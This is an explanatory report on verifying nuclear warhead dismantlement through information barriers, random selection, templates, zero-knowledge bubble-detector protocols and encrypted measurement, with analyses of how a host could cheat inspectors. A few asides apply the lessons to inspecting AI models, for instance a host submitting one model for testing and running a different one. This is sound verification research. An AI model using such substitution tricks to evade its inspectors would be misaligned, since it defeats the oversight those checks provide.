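The finished NG-AMS ran Windows XP Embedded and commercial versions of two analysis programs, which a short script operated by imitating a keyboard and mouse. White reports that it started from a CD-ROM holding about 400 megabytes. Each of the FMTTD's five computers had started from an image roughly the size of a floppy disk, for a total of about 7 megabytes. An inspector of the NG-AMS would therefore have had more than fifty times as much software to check, much of it without published source code.

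The engineering had clear successes. The team calculated an 82.5 per cent chance that the system would run for a hypothetical ten years without a replacement part. A battery-powered clock would have kept running after the watchdog cut the power, so the team found a way to tell the date from two weak radioactive sources on the gamma-ray detector. The sources decayed at different rates, so the ratio of their signals showed how much time had passed. With lead-210 and americium-241, the pair proposed for the next system, the lead signal falls by about 27 per cent in ten years and the americium signal by less than 2 per cent.

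Authentication became harder because commercial manufacturers add features to attract more customers. Dale, DeSimone and colleagues (2009), in *Third-Generation Attribute Measurement System Conceptual Design Report*, recall that some of these features conflicted with the system's security and had to be removed, so the products were no longer quite standard. Every unused feature that remained was another place to check for a hidden switch. Blind buying also worked poorly for specialised radiation equipment, because manufacturers often build it to order and can guess the customer's purpose.

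A blind purchase can protect against tampering with one customer's copy, but not against a hidden function in every copy. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge this concern, since American weapons laboratories had originally written the analysis programs. They expected years of worldwide use to expose any hidden function. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, but less so for a function that activates only when a weapon component is present, because few customers ever measure one.

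### Why a simpler chip went into the computational block

The NG-AMS did use a much simpler part in one place. The FMTTD's computational block was a general-purpose computer with a 386 processor, running fairly involved calculations. In the NG-AMS, a single 8-bit microcontroller, a small processor for simple control tasks, took over that role. Williams and colleagues had recommended the Intel 8051, an old design that many engineers knew well. (Later warhead researchers took the idea of deliberately old processors further.)

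The microcontroller could be so simple because the Windows computer did the main analysis. The microcontroller only had to set the output based on the control panel and the computer's latest messages. An engineer could read its short program and test the circuit with a laptop and a row of lights.

The microcontroller is easier to authenticate than a desktop computer mainly because a person can understand its entire program. Karpius and Williams attribute this advantage to the number of states a machine can be in, which they put at trillions for a desktop computer, far too many to test. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the original 8051's 128 bytes of working memory can hold 2^1024 different patterns, also too many to test.

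The change protected the host's secrets better than it protected the inspector from deception. The microcontroller sat at the point where secret information became non-secret, so its simplicity helped show that only the agreed answer came out. But if the Windows computer sent it a false result, it would still light the wrong lamp. An AI inspection system would have the same weakness. A tiny chip could control the light that shows the result, but repeating part of a large model's training requires powerful modern processors, and the inspector would have to authenticate those too.

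### A system designed for dismantling

The third-generation system (3G-AMS), a 2009 concept by Dale and colleagues, takes the opposite approach to the NG-AMS. It uses custom parts that do only what the measurement requires, with no operating system. Its main method of authentication is random selection, and the modules chosen for dismantling go home with the inspector in a diplomatic pouch.

The designers divided the neutron counter into smaller, interchangeable slabs because a complete counter costs at least $250,000 and has to travel as freight, outside the inspector's constant view. They also put most of the electronics in a single box, where a watchdog checks that the metal shielding around the whole system remains intact.

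Dale and colleagues also removed open mode. Without it, the system needs no doors that open during use and no safeguards for switching between modes, and there is no risk that displayed data will reveal something about secret material nearby. Inspectors can no longer watch the calculations, but the team thought such an inspection would probably be too cursory to find a well-hidden switch. Instead, inspectors would measure reference sources between the secret items, in an order they choose, and see only the lights.

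Los Alamos experts disagreed about how to make the parts easy to inspect. Karpius and Williams preferred hardware because an established industry already reverse-engineers chips. They warned that published source code does not settle what a machine will run, since a compiler has to translate it first. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a rigged compiler that inserted a secret password into a login program and copied the same trick into new versions of the compiler. DeSimone, Thron and MacArthur argued in *Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement System* (2009) for short, simple software, which is easier to adjust and which the parties can compare bit by bit with a trusted copy.

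The concept combined the two approaches, with programs written in C and much of the digital logic on reconfigurable chips. Dale and colleagues admitted that the proprietary tools for programming those chips could be difficult to authenticate. Their main goal was better authentication, but their requirements generally give certification priority when the two conflict.

The project later grew, and Archer's *Third Generation Attribute Measurement System* lists twelve possible attributes covering plutonium, uranium and high explosives. Some might require new kinds of measurement, which would make it harder to keep the equipment minimal. Archer also acknowledges that authentication "has not been truly exercised in the past", and proposes separate teams to represent the host's and the inspector's interests from the start of the design. *Concepts for the Measurements Subsystems of the Third Generation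 Attributes Measurement System* (2012) describes measurement techniques still under consideration at the time.

Commercial equipment was still attractive when speed mattered. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* describes how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built an information barrier around a commercial neutron counter and added its own software for a joint exercise with Britain in 2011. The two countries tested a modified version extensively in 2013 and 2014. The modified version automatically determined the mass of plutonium-240, a narrower task than any earlier American system had attempted.

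## The UK–Norway information barrier

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to design an information barrier together, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had collaborated on verifying warhead dismantlement. The AVNG's designers came from two countries that already knew how to build a nuclear weapon, but Norway has never had one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Norway, under Article II, to seek or accept help in making one, and it also forbids Britain to give such help.

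*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) traces the project to the 2005 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where Britain offered to work with other governments on verification. Early in 2007, researchers from four Norwegian laboratories met British defence officials and staff of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds Britain's warheads. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that studies verification, joined as an independent observer. The Norwegians wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could help build confidence in another country's disarmament. The participants came to think that the rest of the world would trust the result only if such countries were involved.

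Britain also does joint verification research with the United States, and a 1958 agreement allows those two countries to exchange classified weapons information (US Department of Energy, 2017). With Norway, the British experts had to keep such information out of both the design work and the inspection. The partners' follow-up report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), states that they never discussed or used, "either explicitly or tacitly", anything that could help a state make weapons.

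A Norwegian inspector has a legal duty not to receive leaked information, whereas an inspector from a nuclear-armed rival might welcome it. The host may also be unable to explain why it refused a request, because the reasons could be sensitive. Several answers that are harmless separately can together reveal a secret, so the partners suggest that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen them all.

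### The detector, the electronics and the two lights

The designers assumed that each side would trust only equipment it had helped to develop. Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009) add in *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* that complex electronics would be hard to authenticate, and that even a successful authentication would be hard to prove to politicians and officials without technical training. The designers therefore kept the system as simple as they could.

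A germanium detector sits beside the closed container and feeds a portable, battery-powered electronic unit. The unit records the energies of the gamma rays, and its software checks whether they match the declared material. A green light means the material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes its data. AWE built one prototype in Britain, and two Norwegian institutes built another to the same design, both using standard electronic components.

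The first version was built to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope with industrial and medical uses, instead of plutonium so that the two teams could discuss every technical detail. Cobalt-60 is also much easier to identify because its two strong gamma-ray lines are far apart, at about 1,173 and 1,332 keV, while the plutonium lines that the AVNG compared are only about 4 keV apart. Reliable recognition of cobalt therefore shows that a unit's electronics and lights work, but not that its software can grade plutonium.

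The partners took that step after 2010. The later version gives a green light if the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold. This is the AVNG's isotopic test with the ratio inverted, since a 240-to-239 ratio below 0.1 is the same as a 239-to-240 ratio above 10. The later version has no mass threshold. The host would have to declare something about the mass before the inspector could check it.

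In autumn 2012 the team tested this version at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, watched. Each sample contained hundreds of grams of plutonium, and the samples covered a range of isotopic ratios. The team then revised the analysis to improve its accuracy, and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised plutonium standards. They used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or reject a sample under laboratory conditions. They were less sure how to interpret the barrier's light when nobody outside the host's team knows the item's true ratio. They described the barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

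The team also wrote two versions of the software, one in the programming language Ada and one in assembly language. Both do the same mathematics, so the partners could compare how hard each was to authenticate. Assembly language corresponds almost line by line to the machine's binary code. Ada is easier for a person to read, but it needs a compiler, and the inspector risks relying on a rigged one.

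Because the partners published their algorithm, researchers could test it, including some of the Norwegians who had worked on the project. In *Investigating the method of UK–Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019), Reistad, Syed and colleagues ran it on gamma-ray data from the development work. They found some discrepancies in how it fits spectral peaks, whose sizes determine the ratio, and concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021), Syed, Hustveit and colleagues applied it to spent reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive materials. The results agreed well with those of PC-FRAM, an established analysis program, apart from some discrepancies that the researchers attributed partly to those other materials.

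The barrier hides the spectrum, so nobody can spot a badly fitted peak and correct it, as a physicist otherwise could. A host might also exploit the weakness by placing another radioactive source near the plutonium to push the ratio across the threshold. Such spoofing is a concern in both evaluations.

### Choosing units to use and units to dismantle

Even when both sides design the equipment together, a particular unit may not match the design. In the partners' exercises, the host supplied and operated all equipment in the secure area because it would not let foreign electronics near a warhead. Geelhood (2001) had already listed random selection as one way to authenticate such equipment, and recommended building systems from identical, modular parts.

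For a whole barrier, the inspector would follow the procedure that MacArthur and colleagues proposed and choose at random among certified copies, taking some home and leaving others for the measurements. In the inspector's laboratory, specialists can cut open the chips and compare the stored program with the agreed one. The host keeps the units for the measurements, but they stay in the inspector's sight until the work is over.

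The random choice discourages the host from tampering with the equipment. Under the custody rules, the inspector never handles a working unit alone and so can't plant a transmitter in it. The units that the inspector takes home have never been near a secret item. Units that have measured a secret item are kept back, but the UK–Norway barrier's modular construction makes this less wasteful. Before a measurement, the host can replace any module at the inspector's request and hand over the old one for checking. Afterwards, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data.

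Random selection works mainly as a deterrent. In the earlier example, where the inspector used one of ten copies and dismantled another, a host that rigged five had a 28 per cent chance of cheating successfully and a 50 per cent chance of the inspector taking home a rigged copy to dismantle. Rigging only one copy would reduce the risk of exposure to 10 per cent, but the inspector would also have only a 10 per cent chance of using that copy. A host that needed to pass three fake warheads, rigging five copies in a fresh pool of ten each time, would succeed all three times only about 2 per cent of the time.

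Britain and Norway tried the procedure in December 2010, on seals for a warhead container rather than on barriers. NORSAR, one of the Norwegian laboratories, gives the fullest account in *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012). The host offered a selection of seals of an agreed type, none of which had been inside the high-security area. The inspectors chose two sets at random, then took one away and tested it to destruction. The host carried the other in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors watched. The host's staff then attached these seals to the container, and one inspector went up to check them.

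The selection worked, but both sides lost sight of the bag at points on the way to the container. This is a serious failure because all the odds above assume that the inspector uses the unit that was chosen. A host that can swap the unit afterwards has no reason to rig the pool. It can supply ten genuine copies, let the inspector dismantle as many as they like, and substitute a rigged one on the way to the container.

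An earlier exercise, in 2009, suggests a remedy. The inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive and applied it to seals the host had supplied. They photographed the random pattern and later compared it with the one on the installed seal, so the host could not have swapped the seal undetected without copying every speck. Inspectors could mark the case of a barrier the same way, if the host accepted that the mark was harmless.

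### Torland and Luvania

The partners tested their methods in role-playing exercises about two imaginary countries. Torland, which had nuclear weapons, was dismantling its last ten "Odin" gravity bombs and had invited Luvania, which had none, to verify the dismantlement of one. The partners started with a single warhead because they considered this the "easiest" task (Hoibraten, 2011). At first they swapped roles to keep real British procedures out of the exercises. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts, at ordinary research facilities in Norway, and the British played the inspectors.

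After a rehearsal in November 2008, the British team made a familiarisation visit in December to see the buildings and negotiate the terms of the inspection. Reistad and colleagues found that the prospect of an information barrier was important in getting the two sides to agree.

The inspection took place over several days in June 2009. The mock bomb contained a cobalt-60 source. The inspectors first swept the dismantlement area for hidden radioactive material, then sealed the area. They were not allowed to watch the bomb being opened, but at agreed points the hosts brought out the "pit" in a sealed container and, under the inspectors' supervision, measured it with the barrier. The inspectors checked all the other containers with ordinary detectors to make sure no radioactive material was leaving by another route.

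The barrier gave a green light all four times. The British inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the declared process, and the Norwegian hosts were satisfied that they had given away no secrets. Yet there were plenty of problems:

- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal.
- Cloth and screens hid some of the dismantling tools, and could also have hidden a shielded container for smuggling material out.
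- Inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, which gave some of them the chance to make unsupervised measurements.
- Nobody authenticated the equipment that the host supplied. Both teams simply pretended that this had happened.

In December 2010 the partners reversed roles and made the exercise harder. A Norwegian team played the inspectors at an AWE site in Britain, in buildings with no connection to real dismantlement. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to volunteer nothing. The hosts refused to release plans of the building or describe how the container was made. They allowed only four inspectors in at a time, for up to 75 minutes. The inspectors expected 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the hosts counted from the entrance to the building, so changing into protective clothing used up much of the visit.

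The Norwegians saw the container and completed their tasks, but had low confidence in the results. They did not know how the container was built, so they could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether the host could fool a radiation detector. They never worked out a suitable plan for using the barrier. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012), the partners' presentation, concedes that random selection only "went some way to compensate" for using the host's equipment.

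The difference between high confidence in 2009 and low confidence in 2010 came mostly from changes in the hosts' attitude and how much they disclosed, and had little to do with the barrier. The inspectors' confidence is therefore a doubtful measure of how well the methods worked, especially as the published account of the 2009 exercise describes no attempt by Torland to pass off a fake. The partners noticed that relations grew friendlier during that week, and later warned that inspectors may mistake trust in the other party for confidence in the process. From 2013 they ran exercises with university students to study this. King's College London, which helped to design the exercises, defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence and trust as a belief about the other side's intentions.

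The United States and Sweden joined the collaboration in 2015 (Chambers, 2020). In 2017, the four countries practised monitoring a mock nuclear weapon at a British air force base, in an exercise called LETTERPRESS.

### A warhead in a box

None of the measures in the 2009 exercise could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The partners call this the initialisation problem. Their *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop* (2012) describes it as how to make sure that what the host calls a warhead in a box "is really a warhead in a box".

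If Torland had kept the real bomb in a bunker and put a piece of weapons-grade plutonium in the container instead, the plutonium version of the barrier would still have shown green at every stage. The seals would have stayed intact, and the other containers would have been free of radioactive material. The inspectors could have tracked the object throughout without learning that Torland still had its bomb.

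More measurements would make a fake harder to build, and the partners planned to add a mass threshold. But they expected that measuring attributes could show only that an object was consistent with a weapon. Persbo and Bjorningstad call the search for absolute confirmation "a fool's errand", arguing that inspectors could prove more only by opening the weapon and comparing it with a clear guide, which would give away the design.

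The second requirement is custody. Even if the first item is genuine, a later green light applies only to whatever is in the container at that moment. The host could replace the pit with other plutonium of the same grade between two measurements, and the barrier would not detect the swap. Seals, cameras and escorts have to cover those intervals, and the exercises showed how easily people lose track of an object on a short walk.

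AI inspectors would face a similar difficulty if a host submitted one model for testing and ran another. Unlike inspectors of plutonium, they could use a commitment, a short code computed from a file, to check whether two files are identical. But a matching code would not show that the file submitted at the start was the model the host ran.

To fill the gap, the inspectors in 2009 asked for the bomb's history and received redacted documents with serial numbers, dates and signatures, which they could compare with the markings on its casing. The partners judged that such records had limited value unless measurements and other evidence supported them. AWE noted in a study that even a genuine warhead might not come from the stockpile that the treaty is meant to reduce, and that inspectors would need information from the wider arms control regime to find out. Delegates at the 2011 workshop similarly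 suggested that inspectors would be more confident if they could follow weapons through more of their life cycle, instead of starting at the dismantling plant.

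## Templates, zero-knowledge measurement and encrypted computation

The UK–Norway barrier would have accepted any plutonium of the right grade. A template system is stricter because it compares an item's whole radiation spectrum with a stored measurement of a reference item. The spectrum depends on the amount and shape of the nuclear material and on everything around it, so a fake would have to resemble the real weapon in many ways.

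In the 1960s, the United States ran a programme called Cloudgap to test whether it could prove to others that it had destroyed a warhead. Officials concluded that even the least intrusive inspection would reveal many design secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988), Cesar Sastre of Brookhaven National Laboratory imagined an impartial inspector who could examine everything, report one bit of information and then forget the visit. Since no such person exists, Sastre proposed using a machine that would show only the agreed answer and store nothing.

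Sastre also concluded that the host should have the equipment just before the inspection, to check it for hidden transmitters, and that the inspecting country should have it afterwards, to take it apart at home. This order makes sense because the inspecting country loses little if it discovers cheating a few days late, while a leaked design secret is lost immediately and permanently. Later designers kept the host's check but dropped the inspecting country's, so inspectors lost the stage at which Sastre expected them to find tampering.

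### CIVET and TRIS

Brookhaven built a prototype of CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) in the early 1990s, with a germanium detector and a custom circuit board. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes the board, which had no operating system and took four removable memory cards. One card held the program. The inspector supplied a second card containing check codes, and the board halted if any instruction did not match its check code. The host kept the template in scrambled form on a third card, and the board could unscramble it only with data from the inspector's card. The fourth card was working memory that lost its contents without power.

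Russian experts then studied the design for weak points. They worried that memory chips could be disguised as ordinary components and that a radiation source hidden behind a wall could falsify the reading. Some of their remedies were simple, such as measuring the voltage with the power off to find a concealed battery. They also thought CIVET's custom board was easier to inspect than other American prototypes' commercial spectrum analysers, which contained many memory and logic parts to check.

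Sandia National Laboratories took a similar approach with the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). Since 1994, staff at Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads, had used a simpler Sandia instrument to confirm the identity of stored pits. TRIS added an information barrier. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two processors on either side of a steel plate inside a welded steel case. The "red" processor handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. During a measurement, only numbered messages from a fixed list can pass between the two.

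TRIS uses a sodium iodide detector, which blurs the fine gamma-ray lines that the AVNG measured. It reduces the spectrum to 17 broad energy bands and subtracts the background. To confirm an item, it squares the difference from the template in each band and divides it by the expected variance, which includes an allowance for normal differences between weapons of the same type. The average of these values over the bands is called the reduced chi-square. A genuine item should score about 1, and TRIS passes anything below 4, so it tolerates typical differences of up to twice the expected uncertainty.

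The template must remain unaltered between inspections. When TRIS makes a template, the host and the inspector each supply a secret random number. The red processor combines the two numbers to create a signing key, then signs the template with it. The key is lost when the power goes off, but a matching public key lets both sides check the signature later. Neither side can forge a template alone, because neither knows the other's number.

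The inspector can also check the programs by typing in a number, from which TRIS calculates a code for all its software. The code must match the one from an identical processor that the inspector already trusts. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010), in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, report that this check missed the data in one programmable chip, and that the spectrum analyser sat outside the protected case. In the second version, Sandia corrected both faults. The third version, described in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024), puts the red and black sides in separate cases and turns the circuit boards so that inspectors can radiograph them.

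Templates can make fine distinctions. Yan and Glaser describe a blind test in which an Oak Ridge instrument correctly told apart 16 types of weapons and components, although it had no information barrier. Uranium weapons are harder to measure with passive systems such as CIVET and TRIS, because uranium-235 emits low-energy gamma rays that other parts of the weapon readily absorb. The Oak Ridge system could therefore use an outside neutron source to produce a stronger signal.

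All this protects a template once it exists, but it does not solve the initialisation problem that Britain and Norway met. If the template were made from a fake, its signature would still be valid and every matching fake would pass. The parties would still need a trusted reference, or "golden warhead", such as one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile, and would have to keep it under seal and in view until the template was complete. Comparing many items with one another does not remove the need for a trusted reference because, as a Sandia panel pointed out, every item the host ever declared could match the others and still be an empty container.

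### Zero-knowledge neutron measurement

A template system still relies on a computer that holds the secret spectrum and that both sides have to trust. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed never recording the spectrum. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where it means a proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Other researchers apply such proofs to AI computations.

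An earlier paper by the three, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair and picking a new number for each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob learns almost nothing about that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would have been a one in ten chance that Bob left it for last.

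For a warhead, the buckets are bubble detectors, which are glass tubes of gel filled with droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a lasting, visible bubble. The detector has no electronics, and a camera can count the bubbles afterwards. During an inspection, a neutron beam passes through the item and strikes an array of these tubes, forming a crude image of what is inside.

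The host exposes the tubes to neutrons in private beforehand, so that they already contain the complement of the image. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), Glaser and colleagues set the expected total at 1,000 bubbles, the count a tube would reach with nothing in the beam. Suppose that a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 750 bubbles at the edges and 400 in the centre, and that a hoax has a less dense centre:

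| Position | Secret preload | Added by genuine item | Total | Added by hoax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 520 | 1,120 |
| Right | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 |

Neutrons arrive at random, so real totals would scatter around 1,000, typically by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The count in the hoax's centre tube differs from 1,000 by nearly four times that amount. With the genuine item, every tube ends near 1,000, as the inspector could have predicted before the visit.

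The preload has to be random too. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in the centre tube every time, only the last 400 would vary, and the totals would scatter by about 20. An inspector who saw enough totals could infer the secret 400 from the scatter.

A dishonest host could prepare a centre tube with 480 bubbles to suit the hoax, since 480 plus the hoax's 520 also makes 1,000. To prevent this, the host must offer the tubes in pairs, one for the reference warhead and one for the item under inspection, and the inspector decides which tube goes with which. If the inspector swaps them, the reference gives 880 and the hoax 1,120. The host has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, but only 1 chance in 32 over five rounds. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after the fifth round.

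Glaser and colleagues simulated a hoax in which lead replaced the tungsten rings of a test object. With 60 to 65 detectors, fewer than 1 per cent of the fakes went undetected, if the parties accepted that 5 per cent of genuine items would need a second test. A change of isotopes is harder to detect because the 14 MeV neutrons in the beam split uranium-235 and uranium-238 almost equally well, so Glaser and Goldston also simulated a beam of about 300 keV.

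*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the first laboratory test. The team arranged aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, placed seven bubble detectors behind them and added up ten exposures to reach an effective total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the arrangement matched the reference, the readings were consistent with noise, which would produce a deviation at least that large 47 per cent of the time. The test clearly detected three hoaxes: a mirror image of the reference, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing.

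The fourth hoax had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and chance alone would produce so large a deviation 1.3 per cent of the time. A rejection threshold of 5 per cent would have caught it, but a threshold of 1 per cent would not. More neutrons or more rounds would separate such cases better. The experiment included no nuclear material and only one viewing angle.

Philippe and colleagues also calculated the host's chance of cheating successfully in a larger inspection, with one reference warhead and nine declared items. A host whose nine items are all fakes would do best to supply nine preloads made for fakes and one genuine preload. The inspector assigns the preloads at random, so the genuine one has a one in ten chance of going to the genuine warhead. If it goes elsewhere, the host succeeds only if the test misses the mismatch. If the test does so 10 per cent of the time, the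 host's overall chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. That may be low enough to deter cheating, and repeating the test lowers it further.

### What happens when the measurement goes wrong

The count stays secret only if everything matches. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the centre tube in the example would show 600 bubbles, and the inspector could subtract this from 1,000 to learn the secret count. Philippe and colleagues see this risk as a useful deterrent, since a host who tries to cheat could expose a secret. But an honest host whose container is slightly misplaced runs the same risk.

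One of the Sandia panel's main objections in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, was that a small misalignment leaves too many bubbles on one side of an edge and too few on the other, revealing the edge. Even errors too small to notice in one measurement could add up over many inspections. Inspectors would also want to see the system reject a false item before they trusted it, and that rejection could reveal part of the preload.

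The host can remedy some of this by mixing up the tubes before anyone counts them, so that the inspector can see that something is wrong but not where. Glaser and Goldston also suggest photographing the tubes without developing the film. The host can then examine the tubes alone for accidental leaks of information before releasing them, and the inspector can later compare them with the photographs to check that the host has not changed them. The host could still withhold an embarrassing result, and Marleau and colleagues warn that this power would weaken the benefit of the inspector's random choice.

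The panel also doubted that the method is a zero-knowledge proof in the strict sense. A cryptographer can easily repeat a digital test thousands of times, but each neutron measurement might take tens of minutes to hours. The reference warhead also has to be present at every inspection, with its history intact, whereas TRIS needs it only once. The panel saw more promise in letting the inspector choose detectors and items at the last minute, which would also work with other kinds of measurement.

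The Princeton method removes the computer that handles secret data, but the inspector still has to trust the detectors and the preloading, which the inspector cannot watch. The inspector also has to test the tubes afterwards and check that the neutron source delivered the agreed dose. GlobalSpec reports that Sandia researchers later tried a different imaging technique to avoid relying on trust in the detectors and preloading.

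### Filters that encrypt the signal

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hide the measurement with a physical filter. In a 2016 abstract quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Scott Kemp and colleagues announced a method that scrambled the measurement without electronics or software. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reported a test with stand-ins for genuine and hoax warheads.

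The technique works because each isotope absorbs gamma rays at specific energies and then re-emits them. A gamma-ray beam passes through the warhead, which removes some of the rays at these energies. The rest strike an "encryption foil" containing the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. Detectors record what the foil emits, so the reading depends on both the warhead and the foil.

Suppose the reading at one energy is 30 units. The inspector cannot tell whether the warhead let through half the gamma rays to a foil that would have given 60 without the warhead in the way, or three quarters to a foil that would have given 40. But with the same foil in place, a reference warhead and an identical candidate should give the same reading, and a hoax with a different amount of the isotope should give a different one.

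In this example, the inspector must ensure that the foil stays in place or under joint seal, because a host who could swap the 60-unit foil for the 40-unit one between measurements could make two different objects look alike. The host must keep the foil's composition secret for as long as the warhead design is secret, because anyone who learned it later could decode the old readings.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) applies the same principle to neutrons of intermediate energy, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. The paper's simulations distinguished objects such as hollow spheres by comparing them with a reference. Hecla and Danagoulian had not yet studied how ordinary differences between genuine warheads would affect the accuracy or secrecy of the result.

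These methods encrypt the signal before it reaches the detector, so no instrument ever holds the unprotected measurement. In principle, the inspector could then see the detector's full output and record it with familiar electronics. The inspection is more elaborate, however, because it requires aiming a powerful beam at a nuclear weapon, whereas TRIS only measures the radiation the weapon already emits.

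### A processor from the 1970s

The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser kept the computer but looked for one that people could understand. Their measuring device uses the 6502, the 1970s processor that ran the Apple II home computer. Its few thousand transistors are large enough to examine under a microscope, while Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion. Chip factories in the 1970s also had no reason to hide a means of cheating in a warhead inspection decades later. Sastre had wanted a nearly obsolete personal computer for CIVET in 1988, but Kütt and Glaser chose a processor that was already decades old.

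In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020), Glaser, Barak, Kütt and Philippe combine this device with an even older technology, the punched card. The template consists of 12 numbers, one for each band of gamma-ray energy, and takes up 288 of the card's 512 bits. The device reads the card and displays its commitment code, from which nobody can work out the template. Most of the remaining bits are random padding. Without it, an inspector with a good idea of a warhead's spectrum could try likely spectra until one gave the right code.

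Next, the parties measure a trusted reference warhead to confirm that the card describes it. The reference warhead can then be returned, and the inspector only has to check at each inspection that the card produces the same code. The host can keep the card in its own safe, even for ten years, because changing any hole would change the code.

The parties can also place a mask over the card that exposes only a few agreed holes. A mask might show that the count in some band is below a certain limit, or show the whole band dominated by a known calibration source, which would help the inspector check that the detector is working. The host can release more later by cutting a new mask. TRIS cannot do this because it signs the template as a single block.

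The team measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, taking two to three minutes each time, and it passed every time by a wide margin. This is good evidence that the device would seldom reject a genuine item, but comparing the ball with its own template gives little evidence of whether the device would detect fakes. The device stops after a fixed number of counts, so it mainly compares the shape of the spectrum, whereas TRIS also compares its strength. The time taken to reach that number would reveal the strength of the source, so Glaser and colleagues suggest waiting an agreed time before showing the result.

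An old processor can do this job because comparing 12 numbers takes very little computing. The inspector still has to trust the detector, the program and the other components, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier of any design.

### Computing on encrypted readings

Sandia took nearly the opposite approach, using cryptography so that the computer doing the analysis need not be trustworthy. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple prototype that measures a mock warhead and records the results only in encrypted form. Inspectors can take the encrypted record away and analyse it when and where they like, without seeing the original readings.

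An inspector can calculate with numbers without being able to read them. Suppose that the host adds the same secret number, 7,253, to the reference reading and to the candidate reading. If both readings are 400, the inspector receives 7,653 twice and subtracts one from the other to get zero, without learning that either reading was 400. This simple method would reveal the size of any difference between the readings, but more advanced methods can carry out a whole calculation on encrypted data and reveal only its final answer.

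This design changes the inspector's position more than any of the others. Inspectors can repeat the analysis at home on their own computer, instead of relying on a light on the host's machine without knowing what it is wired to. Negus and colleagues also expect that the parties could agree to more sophisticated calculations than older barriers allowed.

But the detector has to take the reading before any software can encrypt it. The secret is briefly held in ordinary electronics, so the host must still make sure that it cannot leak. The inspector also has to know that the encrypted numbers came from the item in the box, because a correct calculation on false readings gives a false answer. Negus and colleagues think inspectors could use their existing tools to gain confidence in how the data are collected and encrypted, but the earlier authentication problems remain in those steps. The MIT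 methods avoid them by encrypting the information before the detector reads it, but only for a comparison that a foil can carry out.

### Replaying random inputs

Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a way to detect whether someone had altered a radiation detector while it was out of the inspector's hands. Their method, described in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, adapts fuzz testing, in which programmers feed software random inputs to find faults.

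The inspector first runs the equipment many times with randomly chosen settings, keeps the list of settings secret and records the output. After the host has had the equipment, the inspector replays the same list and compares the two outputs. This tests the detector, its built-in software and the analysis program together, whereas checking the code of one file could miss a change somewhere else.

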